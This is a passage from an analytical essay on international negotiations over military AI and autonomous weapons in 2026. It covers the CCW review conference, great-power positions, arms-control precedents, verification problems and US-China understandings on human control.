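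Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, defended the changes in an interview with the Russian news site Lenta.ru. He said the two countries were trying to correct the document by removing value judgements and bringing it into line with humanitarian law. He complained that some experts had diluted it with clauses on ethics and human rights. "Of course we value human dignity," he said, but he asked how anyone could turn it into specific treaty provisions.

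He has a point about dignity. A weapons engineer cannot test for it, and negotiators who agree on the word may disagree about what it implies. But his defence covers only some of the provisions that disappeared. Reviewing targets is a specific step that a person either takes or does not take, armies already test equipment for reliability, and traceability means keeping records. These provisions were closer to the concrete treaty language he wanted than to the moral language he criticised.

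### Russia and the agenda of the review conference

The CCW's members hold a review conference about every five years, and the seventh was due to meet in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. The conference could give the expert group a mandate to negotiate a treaty. On 22 October a group of 50 states led by Ireland asked for that mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. They proposed that the expert group meet for three sessions in 2027, totalling 25 days, and present a draft protocol at the end. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed any such timetable. Britain did not join the Irish initiative.

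Delegates needed an agenda before they could discuss any of this, and Russia would not agree to one. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, explains that the dispute was about observers' speaking time. The European Union has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995, and in recent years it has often used its time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia wanted to confine all observers to one slot at the end of the day and require them to speak "in a non-politicised manner". If any state complained that they had not, the chair would have to stop the whole slot. Two smaller CCW meetings on 12 and 13 November, about mines and unexploded munitions, ended without adopting their agendas because of this dispute.

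Russia had given notice in September, when its delegate told the preparatory meeting that the rules of procedure give observers no automatic right to speak, according to the United Nations transcript. He let that meeting go ahead on condition that observers made no accusations against member states, and warned that Russia would otherwise treat its consent as "null and void". Russia presented this as a defence of constructive work. The conduct of a war is relevant at a conference on the laws of war, though a state may fairly ask observers to keep to the subject. Ireland described the Russian terms as "a prospective veto" over what observers say. The United States also objected to them, so it and Russia were not acting as a bloc.

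Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that the quarrel disrupted the opening day, much as the quarrel over sanctions and travel had done in March 2022. In September, Russia called the CCW "the best possible platform" for the subject and said it would work constructively on a new mandate. The disruption is hard to reconcile with that statement unless Russia values the CCW mainly because nothing can happen there without its consent.

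### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

A clear majority of states began the week in favour of negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen wanted to finish within a year. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a count by Stop Killer Robots of 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That support was not enough to secure a negotiating mandate, because the conference decides by consensus.

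*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed. Løvold writes for Lex International, which advocates stronger international law, and he clearly wanted a different result, but his account is the most detailed.

| Time | What the group would do | What it would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate by 2028 | A legally binding protocol |
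| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument with a "presumption" that it would be a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
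| By 3:30 | Elaborate by consensus | An instrument |

Under the CCW, a protocol is a separate treaty that binds the states that accept it. "Instrument" can mean a treaty, a declaration or a list of good practices, so by two in the morning the text no longer specified whether the outcome would be legally binding. Russia still refused, reportedly objecting to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone an hour and a half later. Delegates in the corridors said that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

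The verb that delegates argued over until dawn affects what a government commits to, even though the experts will dispute the text line by line under either verb. A government that agrees to negotiate has accepted that an agreement is the aim, and others can reproach it if it prevents one. If it has agreed only to elaborate an instrument by consensus, it can take part for two years, reject the result and claim to have kept its promise.

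The conference ended just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The expert group now has until 2028 to draft an instrument, and its members will decide only after drafting it whether to recommend a binding protocol or something weaker.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding law. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said people might see the glass as half full or half empty, according to an Associated Press report on ABC News. "Diplomats are very slow," said Frederico Meyer, the ambassador of Brazil, which had joined six other countries in proposing immediate negotiations. The new mandate goes a little further than the 2023 one, because it is for the instrument itself and not just "a set of elements of an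 instrument". At that rate, though, the talks are very unlikely to keep up with the development of the weapons.

### Who blocked the treaty mandate?

Accounts of the conference differ over how much to blame the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes the lack of formal negotiations to Russia, while JURIST and Løvold name both Russia and the United States. On the Friday evening, The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) had mentioned Russia as one of several states delaying the talks.

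Diplomats in the room accused Russia of deliberate filibustering but said the Americans had been looking for words that everyone could accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which again relies on the Guardian. The Americans had, however, proposed taking five years to sort out a mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, replied that states can negotiate a whole treaty in 15 months.

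Russia was therefore responsible for the last and weakest version, but there might have been no treaty mandate even with its consent. The United States was unwilling to commit to a binding protocol. The Guardian also named South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany among the states that resisted new law and preferred a non-binding agreement. But a month earlier France and Germany had signed the Irish call for a negotiating mandate, and the newspaper also listed European states among those willing to accept a protocol. Perhaps the two were ready to negotiate but hoped for a soft result. Because Russia was certain to object, none of these governments had to show what it would have accepted.

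### China at the two meetings

In September China's delegate spoke for less than a minute, judging by the United Nations transcript. He welcomed the expert group's report, supported the "continuous development of rules" within the convention, and hoped that the review conference would agree by consensus on a mutually acceptable mandate. He did not say whether that mandate should be to negotiate a treaty. In November, according to Bot Mutiny, China, Iran and Ukraine were among the states that said they supported or were open to a new protocol.

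This agrees with what China had been saying for a year. In October 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said it considered the CCW the most appropriate forum and would support negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". In a working paper a month later, China (2025) called the convention a crucial platform for agreeing on possible recommendations about autonomous weapons. The ministry's condition allows China to decide at any time that conditions are not yet mature. China apparently did not do so in November 2026, so it was closer to the majority than the United States was.

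Of the three largest military powers, only China expressed any willingness to accept a binding protocol. It risked little by doing so, since Russia was going to object anyway. Still, the record does not support the common view that Russia and China jointly opposed new law.

### Why Washington changed

When the United States also declined, it weakened several explanations for the refusals of 2023 and 2024 that rely on circumstances particular to Russia or China. The summit hosts had shut Russia out, and both governments resented rules that Western states had written and suffered from Western export controls. The United States had none of these grievances. It wrote the Political Declaration, was welcome at every summit and imposes many of the export controls itself. Its refusal showed that a great power can reject such texts without having been excluded or disadvantaged in these ways. The Russian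 and Chinese grievances may still be genuine, and the three governments may each have had different reasons for refusing.

The American case is also a better test than the other two, because the United States endorsed one summit text in September 2024 and declined a similar one only 17 months later, in February 2026. On both dates it was competing with China in military AI and had a large arsenal and leading AI companies, so these factors cannot explain the change by themselves. The most obvious difference is that the government in Washington had changed.

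The Trump administration distrusts international bodies. Its diplomats gave this reason for the vote on Resolution 80/58, and they had told the Security Council much the same that September. It explains the UN votes and the absence in June well, but it explains A Coruña less well, because the summit there neither created a body nor gave anyone control over others.

Klare connects the vote with Trump's call for victory in a "race" for "global dominance in artificial intelligence", and with technology executives' claims that even mild international controls threaten their work. Pete Hegseth's instruction that "speed wins" came a few weeks before the A Coruña summit. Officials' belief in the race argument therefore probably influenced the refusal. But the Biden administration faced the same rival and concluded that the United States could compete and endorse voluntary rules at the same time.

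A third explanation is that American forces now rely on AI in combat and want freedom in how they use it. IANS cites an earlier Post report that the US military used a chatbot made by Anthropic, an American AI company, to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. Twenty officers on duty at any time could have spent almost half an hour on each target, so the review that the two delegations deleted in September would have been possible. But the Guardian cites media reports that the military is aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. Twenty officers would then have 72 seconds for each one, so a requirement to review every target would force the military to employ many more people or slow down.

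This gives Washington a concrete military reason to resist binding rules on targeting, and the timing fits the hardening that diplomats noticed between March and September 2026. It doesn't explain the earlier refusals, because the November 2025 vote and the A Coruña summit both came before the war with Iran. The Pentagon is also rewriting its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate" human judgement, after Trump ordered an update in June. Washington may not want to settle international rules before it has revised its own, but the revision also came after A Coruña, so it doesn't explain the refusal there.

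Oddly, the United States declined voluntary principles in Spain in February but asked for voluntary guidelines in Geneva in September. It probably cares more about who writes the rules than about whether they exist. In the CCW it has a veto and can remove a sentence it dislikes, as it did in September, whereas at a summit run by other governments it could only accept or reject the text. Russia prefers Geneva for a similar reason, although the two countries started from opposite positions. Washington may instead have offered guidelines in Geneva only because it needed an alternative to a treaty, and would have been happy with no agreement at all.

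### Going on without the great powers

The Netherlands, South Korea and Spain, which have led the REAIM summits, are middle powers, meaning states with some influence but less than the United States, China or Russia. Horowitz and Kahn think these countries should carry on by themselves, and that waiting for the United States to settle its approach "would be a mistake". They argue that the middle powers created the process and that its value does not depend entirely on who else attends. Armed forces everywhere are adopting AI and want to learn to use it safely. If they cannot compare experience, each will rely on its own haphazard policies or on none. Horowitz and Kahn would keep inviting the United States and China but would stop worrying about whether they take part. The summits could also take over the training and advice that the group behind the Political Declaration used to offer to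 countries with less expertise.

RSIS agrees that the middle powers can sustain the summits, but doubts that a fourth declaration would achieve much after the first three. It would rather governments worked on putting safeguards into practice. When the A Coruña summit closed, no country had offered to host another.

The main difficulty is that the list of endorsers was shorter in 2026 than in 2023, and many of the missing countries were middle powers. If governments hesitate to sign what Washington might oppose, as Horowitz and Kahn themselves suggest, then the absence of the great powers weakens the countries that are supposed to manage without them. Cooperation among the remaining forty or so could still make their own forces safer, but it would not directly affect the armies with the most advanced systems.

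Supporters of a treaty have a more ambitious plan, which is to negotiate one outside the CCW. Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, said before the review conference that she would be "very surprised" if Russia and the United States accepted any legal limits in the CCW. She urged Norway and others to prepare a parallel process, as states had done for anti-personnel mines. After the conference Løvold concluded that governments serious about the problem would have to go elsewhere. No single state could block a treaty outside the CCW, and 98 governments are at least open to one. But the treaty would bind only the states that joined, and the United States and Russia almost certainly would not.

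Middle powers have rivals of their own, so the two plans carry different risks for them. Better testing and training help a country whatever its neighbour does, but giving up a useful weapon may not help if the neighbour keeps it. South Korea's conduct closely fits this distinction. It has co-hosted a summit and sponsored three UN resolutions on responsible military AI. Its rival North Korea voted against the first two. The Guardian reported that in Geneva in November, South Korea was among the states that did not want to be bound by rules.

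## What rivals have managed to agree, on earlier weapons and on AI

Enemies have agreed to limit weapons many times, occasionally in the middle of a war, despite the risk that a rival would keep what they gave up. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre compare these attempts, from papal bans on the crossbow to Cold War nuclear treaties. They say arms control is the exception when states compete for weapons, and look for what the exceptions have in common.

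### Conditions for arms control

Governments must want a limit and must also be able to carry it out. Lamberth and Scharre divide this into more specific conditions:

- Low military value compared with horror. Armies rarely give up a weapon that wins battles, however cruel it is. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, yet most states have renounced chemical weapons while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals, because nothing else has the same political effect. Horror can mean needless suffering, indiscriminate killing or a greater risk of war.
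- A clear line. Total bans usually hold better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Before the First World War, governments outlawed poison gas only when projectiles released it. Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres, which the wording allowed.
- The ability to comply. A government must control its own forces well enough to keep the rule. Britain and Germany at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. In August 1940 German bombers went off course and hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint ended.
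- The ability to verify. Sometimes inspectors do this. For several nuclear treaties, each side relied on its own intelligence.
- Few necessary parties. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow could often settle a matter between themselves.

Lamberth and Scharre think legal form has little effect, because states have broken treaties and kept informal understandings. In their view, states are usually restrained by fear that the other side will respond in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. He found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. If that is right, whether a protocol is binding, which diplomats argued about in Geneva, matters less than whether armies can notice and answer each other's violations. A written text still helps because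 it defines what counts as a violation.

These conditions are easier to apply in hindsight. Historians may judge that a weapon had little value partly because armies managed without it. Governments before 1914 expected aircraft and gas to cause great suffering, but guessed wrongly how armies would use them and wrote rules that soon stopped making sense. One rule banned bombing "undefended" cities when nobody knew how weak air defences would be. Governments today know even less about what military AI will be worth in ten years.

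### Blinding lasers, 1995

In October 1995 the members of the CCW adopted a protocol on lasers that blind people permanently. States that join it may not use lasers designed for that purpose or transfer them to anyone. The ban does not cover accidental blinding by a laser used lawfully for another purpose, such as measuring the distance to a target.

Blinding lasers met the first condition easily. The Red Cross and other campaigners described young soldiers coming home blind for life, and armies would lose little by giving the weapons up, since they could still dazzle an enemy temporarily or shoot. The negotiators also found a clear line. Lamberth and Scharre point out that the ban covered an intended use and set no limit on a laser's power, so the negotiators did not have to predict how the technology would develop. Few countries had such weapons close to service. The United States and China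 were among those working on them, and both eventually joined the ban, as did Russia.

The protocol has no inspections, yet Lamberth and Scharre judge it a success so far. Disputes have arisen over borderline cases. In 2018 the United States accused China of pointing lasers at American aircraft near the Chinese base in Djibouti and causing minor eye injuries to two airmen. China denied it, and a laser that only dazzles would not have broken the protocol.

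China used the protocol on blinding lasers as the model for its proposed treaty on autonomous weapons. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because armies hardly wanted blinding lasers when they gave them up, while several now want drones that can find their own targets.

### Incidents at sea, 1972

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, aimed guns at each other and sent aircraft low over each other's decks. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. Neither government wanted a captain's bravado to start a war. The United States proposed talks in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and they signed an agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

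The two navies agreed to stay out of each other's formations and to keep ships on surveillance far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews would not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and pilots would not perform aerobatics over them. Each navy would use agreed signals, warn of dangerous exercises and report incidents through its naval attachés. Officers from both sides would meet every year to review complaints.

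The agreement was a confidence-building measure, which reduces the risk of misunderstanding or accident without requiring anyone to disarm. It did not limit the number of ships or weapons. Other confidence-building measures include hotlines between leaders and advance notice of missile tests.

It met every condition on the list. Harassment had little military value and could start a war. Only two parties had to agree, and navies can discipline their captains. Verification was easy because the crew being harassed could see and film the violation. A navy that broke the rules could also expect to be harassed in return on its next voyage.

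Dangerous encounters became less frequent but did not stop. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed. In April 2016 Russian jets flew very low past the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, and the United States protested. But the annual meetings continued through some of the worst years of the Cold War, including those after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Russia took over the agreement when the Soviet Union dissolved.

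### The Biological Weapons Convention

The convention opened for signature in April 1972, a month before the naval agreement, and took effect in 1975. It bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. President Richard Nixon had renounced them for the United States in 1969. Germs act slowly and unpredictably and can infect the army that releases them, and American nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. Other countries might copy a cheap germ weapon more easily than a nuclear one.

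The Biological Weapons Convention separates lawful from unlawful work mostly by purpose, which makes the line hard to draw. It bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may therefore keep anthrax to test a vaccine, and the equipment that grows germs for a vaccine can also grow them for a bomb. The convention has no inspectors to check what the work is for. A state may complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

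The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the authorities blamed on tainted meat. The United States raised suspicions the following year, but outsiders learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, 17 years after the convention took effect.

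Governments later drafted rules to add inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose military and commercial secrets.

Lamberth and Scharre include biological weapons among the bans that have worked. That is generous, because the Soviet Union, which had the largest programme, ignored the convention for most of its first two decades. But most other members do seem to have complied, and no government today admits to having such weapons, so the convention had some success in limiting which states sought them.

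### Nuclear launch decisions and drones that choose targets

"Military AI" is far too broad a category to judge as a whole, because some uses are much better candidates for a limit than others. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity, and a ban on all of it to a 19th-century agreement not to industrialise.

| Condition | AI that decides to launch nuclear weapons | AI that picks targets for drones |
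|---|---|---|
| Military value | Low for most nuclear powers | High, especially where jamming cuts radio links |
| Horror | Extreme, because an error could start a nuclear war | Disputed |
| Clear line | Clear for the launch order, unclear for warnings and advice | No agreed definition |
| Ability to comply | Good: few systems under central control | Poor: thousands of cheap weapons that software updates can change |
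| Ability to verify | Very poor, but a cheat gains little | Very poor, and a cheat may gain a lot |
| Necessary parties | Nine states | Dozens of states and some armed groups |

A leader who let software order a nuclear attack would save a few minutes but give up control of the most important decision a government can make. Automation could be more useful to a state that expects a first strike to kill its leaders before they can respond, because an automatic system might guarantee retaliation and so deter the attack. A government that worries about the survival of its forces or its command would therefore find it harder to agree to rule out such a system.

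The line is also less clear when the person who decides gets advice from software. If a president has ten minutes to respond and a warning system puts the probability of an incoming attack at 95 per cent, the president still makes the decision, but the software has done much to determine it.

Even a promise that covers only the order to launch nuclear weapons would be hard to check, because nuclear command systems are among a state's best-kept secrets. But verification matters less here, since a state that secretly handed that decision to a machine would mostly endanger itself.

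Drones are a harder case in almost every respect. A drone that can choose a target does not need a radio link, so jamming will not stop it, and one operator can launch many of them. People also disagree about how horrifying these drones are. Campaigners object to machines killing people, while Russia argues that such machines may make fewer mistakes.

The Geneva talks show how hard it is to define human control. In 2025 most states supported the chair's phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", according to Bruun and colleagues. India and Israel were among those with doubts, and asked whether the phrase required control at every stage, from design to use. If control at the design stage were enough, an engineer who chose the software's training images could count as the human in control of an attack two years later.

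A narrower rule might do better. Since 2021 the Red Cross has recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people, which would leave armies free to use them against tanks and radar stations. Such a ban would preserve much of the weapons' military value while prohibiting the use that disturbs people most. Compliance would still be difficult to verify, because a drone that can recognise a truck could probably be trained to recognise a soldier.

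### Why software is hard to inspect

The part of a drone that recognises targets is usually a neural network, a file of perhaps millions of numbers that a computer adjusted while learning from pictures. An inspector could read every number and still not know how the drone would react to a school bus. She would have to test the network on many images, and would learn only how it behaved on those.

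She would then need to know that the army was using the same file. Engineers can calculate a short digital fingerprint that changes whenever a file changes, so she could compare the tested version with the one on a particular drone. But the army could keep a second version elsewhere and load it in a routine update on the first day of a war. A state can hide software on a computer, without the factories, fuel and test sites that a secret missile programme needs.

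Inspecting military AI would also expose secrets. An inspector who learned which shapes a drone treats as tanks could tell her own army how to disguise its tanks. Inspectors checking a limit on the number of missiles, by contrast, can count them without learning how they find their targets.

Lamberth and Scharre list several ways round the problem. One is to accept intrusive inspections despite their drawbacks. Another is to regulate what outsiders can see, such as the size, weight or payload of an autonomous vehicle, or how it behaves. States might agree, for instance, that uncrewed boats will carry no missiles. Inspectors would not need to see any code, and a hidden change in the software could do only limited damage. But such a rule would also restrict uncrewed boats that a person steers remotely, so navies would give up more by accepting it.

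A third way is to control computing hardware. Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed this idea in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They proposed six overlapping methods, so that if one failed, another might detect cheating. These included security features built into AI chips, monitoring devices attached to the chips, and personnel-based measures such as whistleblower programmes. They acknowledged that much of the technology still had to be built and tested.

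Their plan covers the development and use of AI that requires thousands of advanced chips. Countries might one day use it to verify a limit on the most powerful models, including those that help commanders plan a campaign. It would do little to limit small drones, because a neural network that recognises vehicles needs far less computing power and can run on a cheap chip inside the weapon.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe proposed watermarks and special hardware, which would deal with military systems more directly, but only if states marked those systems honestly. Dodge and Hochberg see company secrets as a further obstacle, and write that proprietary models "make effective verification impossible".

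In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested another approach, meant to check whether a person had approved an attack. Armed forces would keep a sealed record of each attack and deposit the record's digital fingerprint with an international body when the attack took place. If someone later complained, the armed force responsible would have to produce the record, and the fingerprint would show whether anyone had altered it. This would protect most secrets until there was a complaint. The record could not show whether the officer had thought about the target or just approved the attack after two seconds, and an army at war might refuse to hand over its records.

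No method on this list would reliably catch a state that hid an autonomous mode until it needed to use it. Once it did so in battle, its enemy could examine wreckage and captured drones, so a wartime rule might depend more on retaliation than on inspectors.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Washington and Beijing have so far avoided these problems by agreeing on things that need little or no verification. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments published the understanding, so neither can easily deny it.

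The Lima statement has no legal force, so it did not bind Biden's successor, who took office two months later. Neither side can inspect the other's command system. The statement required nothing new of the United States. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon had already promised a human role in every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision, a broader commitment than the one in Lima. China gave up more, at least on paper, because it had not made such a promise jointly with the United States before.

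After Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) records that the White House used nearly the same words but called the technology "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. China said the next exchange would take place "in November", while the White House said "by November".

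Neither text mentions weapons. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, called for a way for each government to alert the other quickly when one of its own country's models was involved in a serious incident. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning.

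China's commerce ministry described the first session of the dialogue as part of US-China economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials may be well placed to discuss companies' models and chips, but they have no authority over military drones. American and Chinese officials had met once before to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024, but did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

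The September announcement about the armed forces may prove more useful. The two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The Chinese statement gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and did not connect the memorandum with AI. But the memorandum would be between the militaries, which would have to explain why a drone had strayed or opened fire. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought the emphasis on such working-level contacts was meant to make stability outlast the leaders' personal relationship.

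### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the agreement from the same interview, and they differ:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
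- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

If a general orders an attack across a border with 500 drones that choose their own targets after launch, the attack satisfies the last version because a human launched the operation. It breaks the first version if choosing a target counts as a military decision. The first version is wider and would restrict weapons that both countries are developing. The last would restrict almost nothing, since no government is likely to let software start a major operation by itself.

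No written statement from the talks contains the agreement. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xi was urging this for AI in general, and the account does not mention military decisions, so it neither confirms nor contradicts what Bessent said. After Lima, by contrast, both governments published the same commitment.

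Bessent insisted that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". Four days before he spoke, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. On the day of the talks, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The American government was thus willing to discuss a limit with its main rival while competing with it and refusing wider rules.

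| Understanding | Who announced it | What it covers | What it binds anyone to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Both governments | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | A political commitment, with no legal duty or inspection |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Both governments | Risks and benefits of AI | Attending talks |
| AI incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments | AI incidents, which neither has defined | Setting up the channel, with no published duty to use it |
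| Military memorandum, planned in September 2026 | Both governments | Crisis communication and prevention | Concluding a text "as soon as possible" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | The US treasury secretary | Human involvement in "any" or "major" military decisions | Nothing in writing |

The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. They could make the Shenzhen understanding more useful by publishing one sentence that both accept, even if it is the narrow version.

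### Russia's position on human control of nuclear weapons

Britain, France and the United States promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of actions critical to nuclear decisions, and China joined a narrower statement in Lima in 2024. Russia appears to be the only permanent member of the Security Council that has not made a comparable public commitment. It voted against the General Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command, but so did Britain, France and the United States.

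Russia's published nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, which is close in substance to what Biden and Xi affirmed. But it is a national rule about who holds authority, and Russia can change it without breaking a promise to anyone. It also leaves open how far software may shape the information the president receives.

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Accounts differ about how automatic it was, and many describe a crew in a bunker who would make the final decision. If Russia still has some version of it, officials may not want to discuss publicly which steps humans control. Russia may also have stayed out because it dislikes the forums and sponsors, as it does with other texts on military AI. So its silence is weak evidence that it plans to let a machine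 make the decision.

The United States and Russia own most of the world's nuclear warheads, so a mistake by either could do the most damage. Washington's understanding with Beijing does not cover Russia. If Russia's doctrine accurately describes its practice, a bilateral promise would require Moscow to change little.

### Do agreements bind only the honest?

Dodge and Hochberg cite the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet arms control as precedents for Chinese cheating. They also argue that complying has a hidden disadvantage, because treaties limited what the United States could learn about the restricted weapons while a violator went on learning.

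Biopreparat is a better example for Dodge and Hochberg than Versailles. Soviet scientists spent years studying how to turn germs into weapons after their American counterparts had stopped, and the West did not know how large the programme was. Better inspections would not have solved the problem with Versailles because, as Dodge and Hochberg themselves write, the other powers knew that Germany was breaking the treaty but lacked the political will to enforce it.

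Morrow's research also partly supports them. A democracy's domestic institutions can make it more likely to keep complying after its opponent has stopped. But he also found that one-sided restraint was rare, which suggests that democracies do not keep honouring broken agreements for long.

The sceptics also need to show that the honest party lost something. The United States had given up biological weapons before the convention existed, for reasons that did not depend on Soviet good faith, and it kept a nuclear arsenal that could deter a biological attack. The Soviet programme was dangerous, especially to people who lived near its plants, but it gave Moscow no usable advantage. The convention survived 17 years of hidden cheating because its other members did not much want biological weapons. In the repeated game, where cheating is profitable, that much of it would have been more than enough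 to ruin an agreement.

A government can therefore accept some limits even if it expects its rival to cheat. For example, a state has good reason to have humans decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, whatever other states do. At least for Ukraine and Russia, a ban on drones that choose their own targets is not such a limit, because an army that complied alone could lose ground when its drones were jammed. Dodge and Hochberg's warning is sound for this kind of ban, and nobody has yet designed a way to verify compliance that would resolve it.

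Modest steps like these can change what rivals do, as they did for the navies of 1972. Each navy had been taking risks partly because the other did, and both were better off once they stopped. The objection that rivals agree only to what they would have done anyway still has some weight, because Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control works best for weapons of little value. But agreements can also make later ones easier. Lamberth and Scharre think the ban on anti-personnel mines probably made the ban on cluster munitions possible. This does not happen automatically, as the single round of US–China talks in 2024 shows.

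Michael Horowitz and Scharre proposed in 2021 that states apply the naval model to autonomous systems. In December 2016, a Chinese navy ship had already seized an American underwater drone that was collecting ocean data in the South China Sea, returning it five days later. If an armed drone malfunctioned near a warship, the captain would have to guess whether its owner had ordered an attack. The two navies could agree in advance on how close such craft may come, how crews can identify them, and whom to call when one stops responding to commands. Each side could observe most of the other's violations directly, without inspecting any software. Officers would be better placed than trade negotiators to write these rules, which would fit naturally in the memorandum that the two militaries promised in September.
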